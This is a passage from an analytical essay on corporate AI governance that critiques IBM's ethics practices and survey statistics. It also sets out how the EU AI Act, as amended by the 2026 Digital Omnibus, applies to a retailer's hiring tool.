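IBM has moved its diversity programs away from the culture Boinodiris recommends. HR Brew's *IBM reverses course on decades of DEI efforts* (2025) relayed reports that the company had closed its diversity department, abolished a Diversity Council dating from the 1990s and ended its allyship training. IBM reportedly cited legal factors and the "inherent tensions of practicing inclusion" in its message to employees. Missouri had sued the company in 2024, alleging racial preferences in hiring.

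Later events support the reports, at least in broad terms. In April 2026 IBM agreed to pay $17,077,043 to settle federal allegations that its diversity practices discriminated against employees and applicants, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *IBM Pays $17 Million to Resolve Allegations of Discrimination*. IBM denied misconduct. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *DOJ Announces $17 Million False Claims Act Resolution* notes that IBM received credit for ending or modifying some of the challenged programs.

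None of this shows that IBM's AI reviews got worse, since a board can include lawyers, researchers and designers without a corporate diversity department. But in 2024 IBM said that its employee groups, formed around a shared interest or background, helped inform the board's positions, and Boinodiris argues that people with different life experiences notice different harms. If she is right, IBM should want to know whether its reviewers have lost any knowledge of such harms because of the changes. The changes also show that a cultural safeguard is vulnerable to lawsuits and politics unrelated to AI.

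### What executives report

Boinodiris's work draws on surveys by IBM's research arm, the Institute for Business Value, for evidence about other companies. She is the first-named author of the institute's October 2024 report, *The enterprise guide to AI governance*, and contributed to its October 2025 report, *The AI ethics trust engine*, which is based on a survey of 915 executives in 19 countries.

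The 2025 survey suggests that most companies lack the practices she recommends. Only 37% of the executives reported an AI inventory, 34% reported employee training in AI ethics, and 26% reported ethics ambassadors embedded in the business, a role similar to IBM's focal points. These figures overstate full adoption because they combine "some or full adoption". Stated principles were the most common practice, at 43%. When asked about obstacles, 67% named the availability of skilled people, 65% named training at scale, and 60% named money. This fits her diagnosis, but the percentages are close enough that a company could reasonably address money first.

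The IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in motion*, a 2026 study with the Dubai Future Foundation, draws on responses from 1,006 senior executives. Boinodiris also contributed to it. Only 27% of organizations knew where their AI was in use, and 18% kept a current inventory.

Readers who try to follow a trend through these reports will run into trouble:

| Measure | Earlier report | Later report | What differs |
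|---|---|---|---|
| Companies doing impact assessments | 74% (2024) | 30% (2025) | "Ethical impact assessments" of generative AI initiatives; later, adoption of "AI/data impact assessments" as a formal practice |
| Companies with an AI inventory | 37% (2025) | 18% (2026) | Partial or full adoption; later, a complete and current inventory |
| Ethics share of AI spending in 2024 | 4.6% (2024) | 7.0% (2025) | Separate surveys |

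Companies almost certainly did not abandon more than half of their impact assessments in a year. An executive whose company has held a few meetings about a chatbot can truthfully agree that "we conduct ethical impact assessments" but not say that it has adopted a formal assessment process. The mix of respondents may also have changed, but readers cannot check because the 2024 guide gives no sample size for the 74%. The lower figure is the better guide to routine practice because the executives were rating one item in a list of specific mechanisms. It is also more consistent with what Boinodiris and her colleagues report about careless forms.

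IBM compared a 2024 spending projection of 4.3% with the 7.0% that executives reported a year later, and concluded that companies were spending more on ethics than they had planned. But the two figures come from different surveys, so the gap may partly reflect who answered.

### Does spending on ethics raise profits?

*The AI ethics trust engine* claims that companies in the top quarter for ethics spending had 34% higher operating profit from AI in 2023 than those in the bottom quarter. The top group spent at least 10% of its AI budget on ethics, and the bottom group spent 5% or less.

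IBM asked by what percentage AI had changed a business unit's operating profit, then compared the averages of the top and bottom groups. If AI raised profit by 5.0% in the bottom group and 6.7% in the top one, the second figure is 34% higher than the first, but the gap is only 1.7 percentage points. The result therefore doesn't mean that ethics adds a third to a company's profits. The scale on IBM's chart of the results stops at 9%, so the gap could not exceed about 2.3 points on that scale (9 − 9/1.34).

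The executives also estimated the figures themselves, and few companies can separate AI's effect on profit from other influences that year. Even if the estimates are accurate, the comparison cannot show that ethics spending caused the gap. A company with good data and experienced engineers may earn more from AI and also have more money for ethics. IBM Institute for Business Value researchers acknowledge that ethics spending explains only a modest part of AI's benefits and that the link probably reflects how mature a company's AI is. They are bolder in their introduction, where they write that the research "helps resolve this debate" over whether ethics is a business necessity.

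The 2026 study has a similar problem. Its headline is that "orchestration", a software layer that coordinates a company's AI systems and enforces rules on them, brings six times the productivity gain of compliance alone. The chart beneath divides the total gain among five capabilities:

compliance 16 + transparency 31 + risk management 20 + ethical AI 16 + orchestration 17 = 100

The "six times" figure is 100 divided by 16, so it compares all five capabilities together with one of them. Orchestration contributes about as much as compliance. Transparency contributes most, which strengthens the case for Boinodiris's inventories and factsheets more than the case for a new software platform.

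IBM has an interest in selling governance, so the surveys' simple counts are more trustworthy than their claims about profit and productivity. But that interest is no reason to dismiss the surveys, which report low adoption figures that hardly flatter IBM's clients.

### What an outside survey adds

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) comes from the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, and Credo AI, which also sells governance software. More than 670 people in 45 countries answered its survey in spring 2024. The report is also biased, since the IAPP's members benefit when companies hire more people like them, but it did not depend on IBM.

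Its results support Boinodiris's point about knowledge. The two most common obstacles to AI governance were poor understanding of the technology and poor understanding of the company's obligations, at 49% each. 32% of respondents named budget constraints, and only 10% named a lack of board support. Yet 44% had trouble reporting on AI governance because it had no clear mandate. Boards apparently approve of governance more often than they decide who has the power to carry it out, which is close to her complaint about missing funded mandates.

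Organizations did not agree on who should lead AI governance. Privacy teams had primary responsibility in 22% of them, legal and compliance teams in another 22%, and IT in 17%. About 39% had an AI governance committee.

### One accountable leader or a shared duty?

The IBM reports that carry Boinodiris's name seem to conflict on who should be accountable for AI governance. In the 2024 guide, IBM tells companies to empower one senior executive, so that governance does not fail through "fragmented ownership and fuzzy accountability". In the 2025 survey, 53% of organizations considered their governing bodies for AI ethics ineffective, and IBM suggests the reason is that they use "single-function accountability models" for work that crosses departments.

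IBM's survey does not establish that explanation, because the researchers don't publish the comparison needed to test it, which is how effective governance was in companies with single and shared arrangements. The most common accountable body was an AI ethics board, found in 19% of organizations, and such boards usually bring several departments together. In the IAPP and Credo AI survey, only 15% named a siloed governance team as an obstacle.

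Companies can still follow both pieces of advice if they separate final accountability from responsibility for the work. Several of the retailer's departments can test and monitor the hiring tool while the head of recruitment remains accountable for the decision to use it.

The distinction leaves a harder problem, because the retailer now has two accountable people. The head of recruitment answers for the tool, and the governance leader answers for AI across the company. If they disagree about launching the tool, dividing up the work does not settle whose decision stands. They need a rule, for example that the governance leader can block a launch and only the chief executive can overrule the block. The IBM Institute for Business Value's 2026 study makes a similar point, warning that accountability "thins out" if several executives share ownership without clear decision rights.

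Naming a leader without giving that person control doesn't work either. Georgia CEO's *New IBM Study Finds CIOs & CTOs Face Growing AI Control Gap* (2026) reports on another IBM survey, of 2,000 technology executives. Two-thirds said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, and 70 percent said teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track. These companies can answer Boinodiris's question about who is accountable, but the person they name may be unable to stop anything.

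Older interview studies describe the same gap from the staff's point of view. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova et al., 2021) found that practitioners commonly struggled with a lack of accountability, misaligned incentives and decision-makers who reacted only to outside pressure. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) found that ethics staff at technology companies had trouble getting attention when product launches came first, and that frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on. Staff who raised concerns took personal risks, especially if they came from marginalized groups, which supports Boinodiris's emphasis on psychological safety. But launch targets and reorganizations are management decisions, and ethics training for staff would not change them.

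IBM has not fully adopted the single-leader model. Its board has two chairs and decides as a group, under a committee of senior executives, while focal points handle routine cases. That may be sensible for a company of more than 250,000 people, and Boinodiris sometimes speaks of an accountable team rather than a person. Still, "client zero" is more a test of a committee with a clear route for hard cases than of the one empowered executive in her guide.

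## How her advice compares with the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not require IBM to have either a committee or a single accountable executive. Boinodiris nonetheless wants governance leaders to follow the law closely. In the IBM article on accountability, she describes AI regulation as constantly changing, with countries, states and cities all adding rules. She also notes that people have successfully sued companies and government agencies over faulty models. She treats compliance as a minimum, since a system can be "lawful but awful".

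In her December 2024 Q&A, Boinodiris said that Europe seemed to be "leading the charge in a lot of ways" on AI governance, though she conceded that it invested far less in AI than the United States. She hoped the EU would show the world how to teach AI literacy across disciplines and how to certify outside auditors who could hold organizations accountable for "rogue models".

IBM's public position is narrower. In *Responsible AI*, an episode of the company's podcast Smart Talks with IBM, Christina Montgomery, who then chaired the ethics board, argued that regulation should focus on specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Jochen Friedrich, an IBM technical relations executive, put standards and tools first in his slides for a talk, *EU AI Act* (2025), whereas Boinodiris would put people first. IBM sells help with the Act, but Gentile's *Preparing for the EU AI Act* includes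 a notice that IBM does not promise its products or services will make a client compliant.

### What applies in December 2026

Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain that the Act is built on Europe's product-safety regime and assigns AI systems to risk tiers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four tiers. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. It sets detailed duties for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, and most other AI falls into the lowest tier. This mostly matches what Montgomery asked for, although a separate chapter covers general-purpose models regardless of how they are used.

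The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. In the hiring example, the software supplier is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The main dates are now:

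| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Eight of the nine bans; AI literacy | February 2, 2025 (weaker literacy duty from July 27, 2026) |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Most other rules, including transparency | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list (Annex III), including hiring | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
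| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I) | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonized standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus more cosmetic than real and says Brussels mainly gave itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay does not change.

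For the next year, then, most of what Boinodiris recommends for a hiring tool goes beyond what the Act requires.

### A weaker duty on literacy

Boinodiris thinks nobody can deal with bias, privacy or job losses without literacy, so she called it the most important ethical issue for AI, with accountability a close second. Article 4 of the Act covers literacy, but the Omnibus weakened the requirement. The original article required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

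Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* describes the duty as softened, while AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) emphasizes that it remains mandatory. Both are accurate, since a company that does nothing breaks the law, but one that trains its staff sensibly has probably complied even if some of them learn little. A fully compliant company could therefore still employ the model owner who thought good intentions ruled out bias.

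The new article still requires companies to consider the people on whom they will use the AI, an idea close to Boinodiris's. A general course on writing prompts may therefore not be enough for recruiters who use AI to rank applicants.

The European Union justifies the change by saying that strict duties burdened smaller companies in particular, and that literacy should be "a strategic priority, regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". She might partly accept this reasoning. But the change leaves people like her to persuade companies that good training is worth the money, without published results to point to.

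### Her practices beside the legal text

Most of the practices she recommends have a counterpart in the Act, but the duty often falls on the company that makes the system rather than the one that buys it.

| What Boinodiris recommends | Closest duty in the Act | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy training | Support staff literacy (Art. 4) | Providers and deployers |
| Impact assessment form | Manage risks throughout the system's life (Art. 9); assess the impact on fundamental rights (Art. 27) | Providers; some deployers |
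| Factsheet | Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Providers |
| Observable systems | Automatic logs (Art. 12), kept for at least six months (Art. 26) | Providers build them in; deployers keep those they control |
| People able to stop a system | Design for human oversight (Art. 14); competent overseers with authority (Art. 26) | Providers; deployers |
| Funded mandate | Quality management, including an accountability framework (Art. 17) | Providers |
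| Regular audits | Monitoring after sale (Art. 72); monitoring in use (Art. 26) | Providers; deployers |
| Inventory of all AI | None | – |
| Ethics board, diverse design teams | None | – |

The Act is closer to Boinodiris's advice on a funded mandate than the table suggests. Under Article 17, a provider must set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff and plan its resources. A deployer must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. This is close to Boinodiris's description of a governance leader's job. But the duty concerns the operation of one high-risk system, and the overseer could be a recruiter with no say over what the company buys next.

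The Act does not require companies to keep an inventory of their AI systems, but it gives them a strong practical reason to build one, because they cannot tell which systems are high-risk until they know what they have. The lawyers interviewed in Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Legal Considerations of AI* advise companies to begin with an internal audit of their existing AI tools. The Act gives companies no similar reason to set up an ethics board.

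### Who checks the supplier's work?

The Act falls well short of Boinodiris's hope for certified outside auditors. Among the high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can require an outside assessor. A supplier of hiring software assesses its own product. It must then sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE marking and register the system, duties that Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the Act. A retailer that sees the CE marking could easily mistake it for an independent assessment of the software.

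The EU does have official outside assessors, called notified bodies. The Omnibus introduced a list of codes for their areas of expertise, including one for AI agents. So the EU has set up part of what Boinodiris wanted but gives these assessors little to do outside biometrics and regulated products. They also check systems mainly before sale. If a model goes wrong later, national market surveillance authorities are responsible for investigating.

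Self-assessment still puts some pressure on suppliers, since authorities can demand their documents and fine them for misleading answers. An outside auditor whom the supplier chooses and pays might also be lenient. But self-assessment depends on the supplier's staff recognizing problems and reporting them honestly, and the careless forms that Boinodiris and her colleagues describe are a reason to doubt that staff always will.

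### A retailer's duties for a bought hiring tool

If the retailer hires in the EU in December 2026, it must support its recruiters' AI literacy and must not use AI to read emotions at work. Data protection and equality law also apply. Using the tool that shortlisted 47% of men and 38% of women could already be unlawful indirect discrimination, unless the retailer can justify marking applicants down for career gaps.

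From December 2, 2027, Article 26 adds duties for deployers. The retailer would have to:

- follow the supplier's instructions and appoint competent overseers with authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the tool, and if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend it and tell the supplier and the authorities;
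- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using the tool, and tell workers' representatives and affected staff before using it on employees who apply for other jobs.

Applicants could complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of a decision, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Countries may also have rules that favor workers more. But the retailer would not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. That requirement covers public bodies, private companies providing public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems, according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*.

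The retailer might escape the Article 26 duties. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterward. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* points out. It also extends to later copies of the same model, so a retailer could in principle buy an unchanged tool in 2029 without taking on these duties. But public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if nothing changes. Hiring software changes often, and a factsheet that records every supplier update, as Boinodiris recommends, would help the retailer work out which updates are significant.

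A recruiter could also create the opposite problem by asking a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. If the retailer turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is, it can become the provider and take on a provider's much heavier duties. The Omnibus requires the original supplier to help a new provider with documents and technical access, unless the supplier clearly ruled out high-risk use. In that case, the retailer might have to give regulators documentation that it has no right to obtain. That risk is a good reason to track all AI and tell employees what they may do with it, as Boinodiris insists.

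For the bought tool, her program would add a named owner at the retailer, a contractual right to test the software, and a comparison of shortlisting rates before launch. It would also bring in people from several disciplines to ask whether the retailer should rank applicants by software at all. The Act doesn't require a deployer to do any of this. The Omnibus makes testing for bias easier, though still optional, by letting deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Other data must be inadequate for the purpose, access must be limited, and the company must delete the data afterward.

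### What the fines cover

The Act's highest maximum fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, applies only to the banned practices. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including a deployer's duties under Article 26, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information.

For a large company, the higher figure in each pair applies. If the retailer has a turnover of €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million for neglecting human oversight of the hiring tool once that duty applies, and up to €140 million for using banned emotion recognition on its staff. For smaller companies, the lower figure applies to breaches of the duties in Article 26. A "small mid-cap" with a turnover of €100 million would face a fine of at most €3 million.

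Article 4, the AI literacy requirement, is not among the duties in the 3% tier. Member states decide the penalties for neglecting literacy, except where the EU's AI Office supervises a company directly and can fine it for breaching any applicable provision. The 7% figure is therefore the wrong fine for a consultant to cite when selling literacy training.

### Do rules move companies more than culture does?

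There is a good case that legal rules get companies to act. An executive who ignores an ethics course has a reason to act when a fine could reach €60 million. The bank that has an independent unit to review its model cards is in a heavily regulated industry, and IBM ended or changed diversity programs under legal pressure. Rules can also change who does what inside a company, a theme of *The EU AI Act's Silent Impact on Corporate Roles* (Passador, 2025). For a governance leader with no budget, a legal deadline may be the best argument for getting one.

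The Omnibus delayed the rules on hiring tools by 16 months, from August 2026. A company that governed its AI only to meet that deadline could put the work off, but one whose board had its own reasons would presumably carry on.

Boinodiris argues that relying on law leaves "lawful but awful" systems in place. The retailer's tool might, for example, mark down applicants with long bus journeys because they tend to quit sooner. Poorer applicants would lose out. The EU's employment equality directives do not list poverty as a protected ground, so the tool could well be legal, but many retailers would be ashamed to explain it to their customers.

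She is right that the law doesn't cover such cases, but a company's culture won't necessarily prevent them either. The bus-journey rule might save the retailer money, and a manager who objected would be asking colleagues to give up that saving when the law doesn't require it. The objection is likely to succeed only if someone with authority has already decided that the company should uphold its values even when doing so costs money. The funded mandate she recommends is therefore more important for lawful harms than for unlawful ones, where a regulator may eventually step in.

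After December 2027, researchers could compare how carefully companies oversee hiring tools that fall under the new duties with how carefully they oversee older tools that are exempt. If the exempt tools got much less attention, that would be some evidence against relying on culture. The comparison would be rough, because the companies that care least might deliberately keep their old tools.
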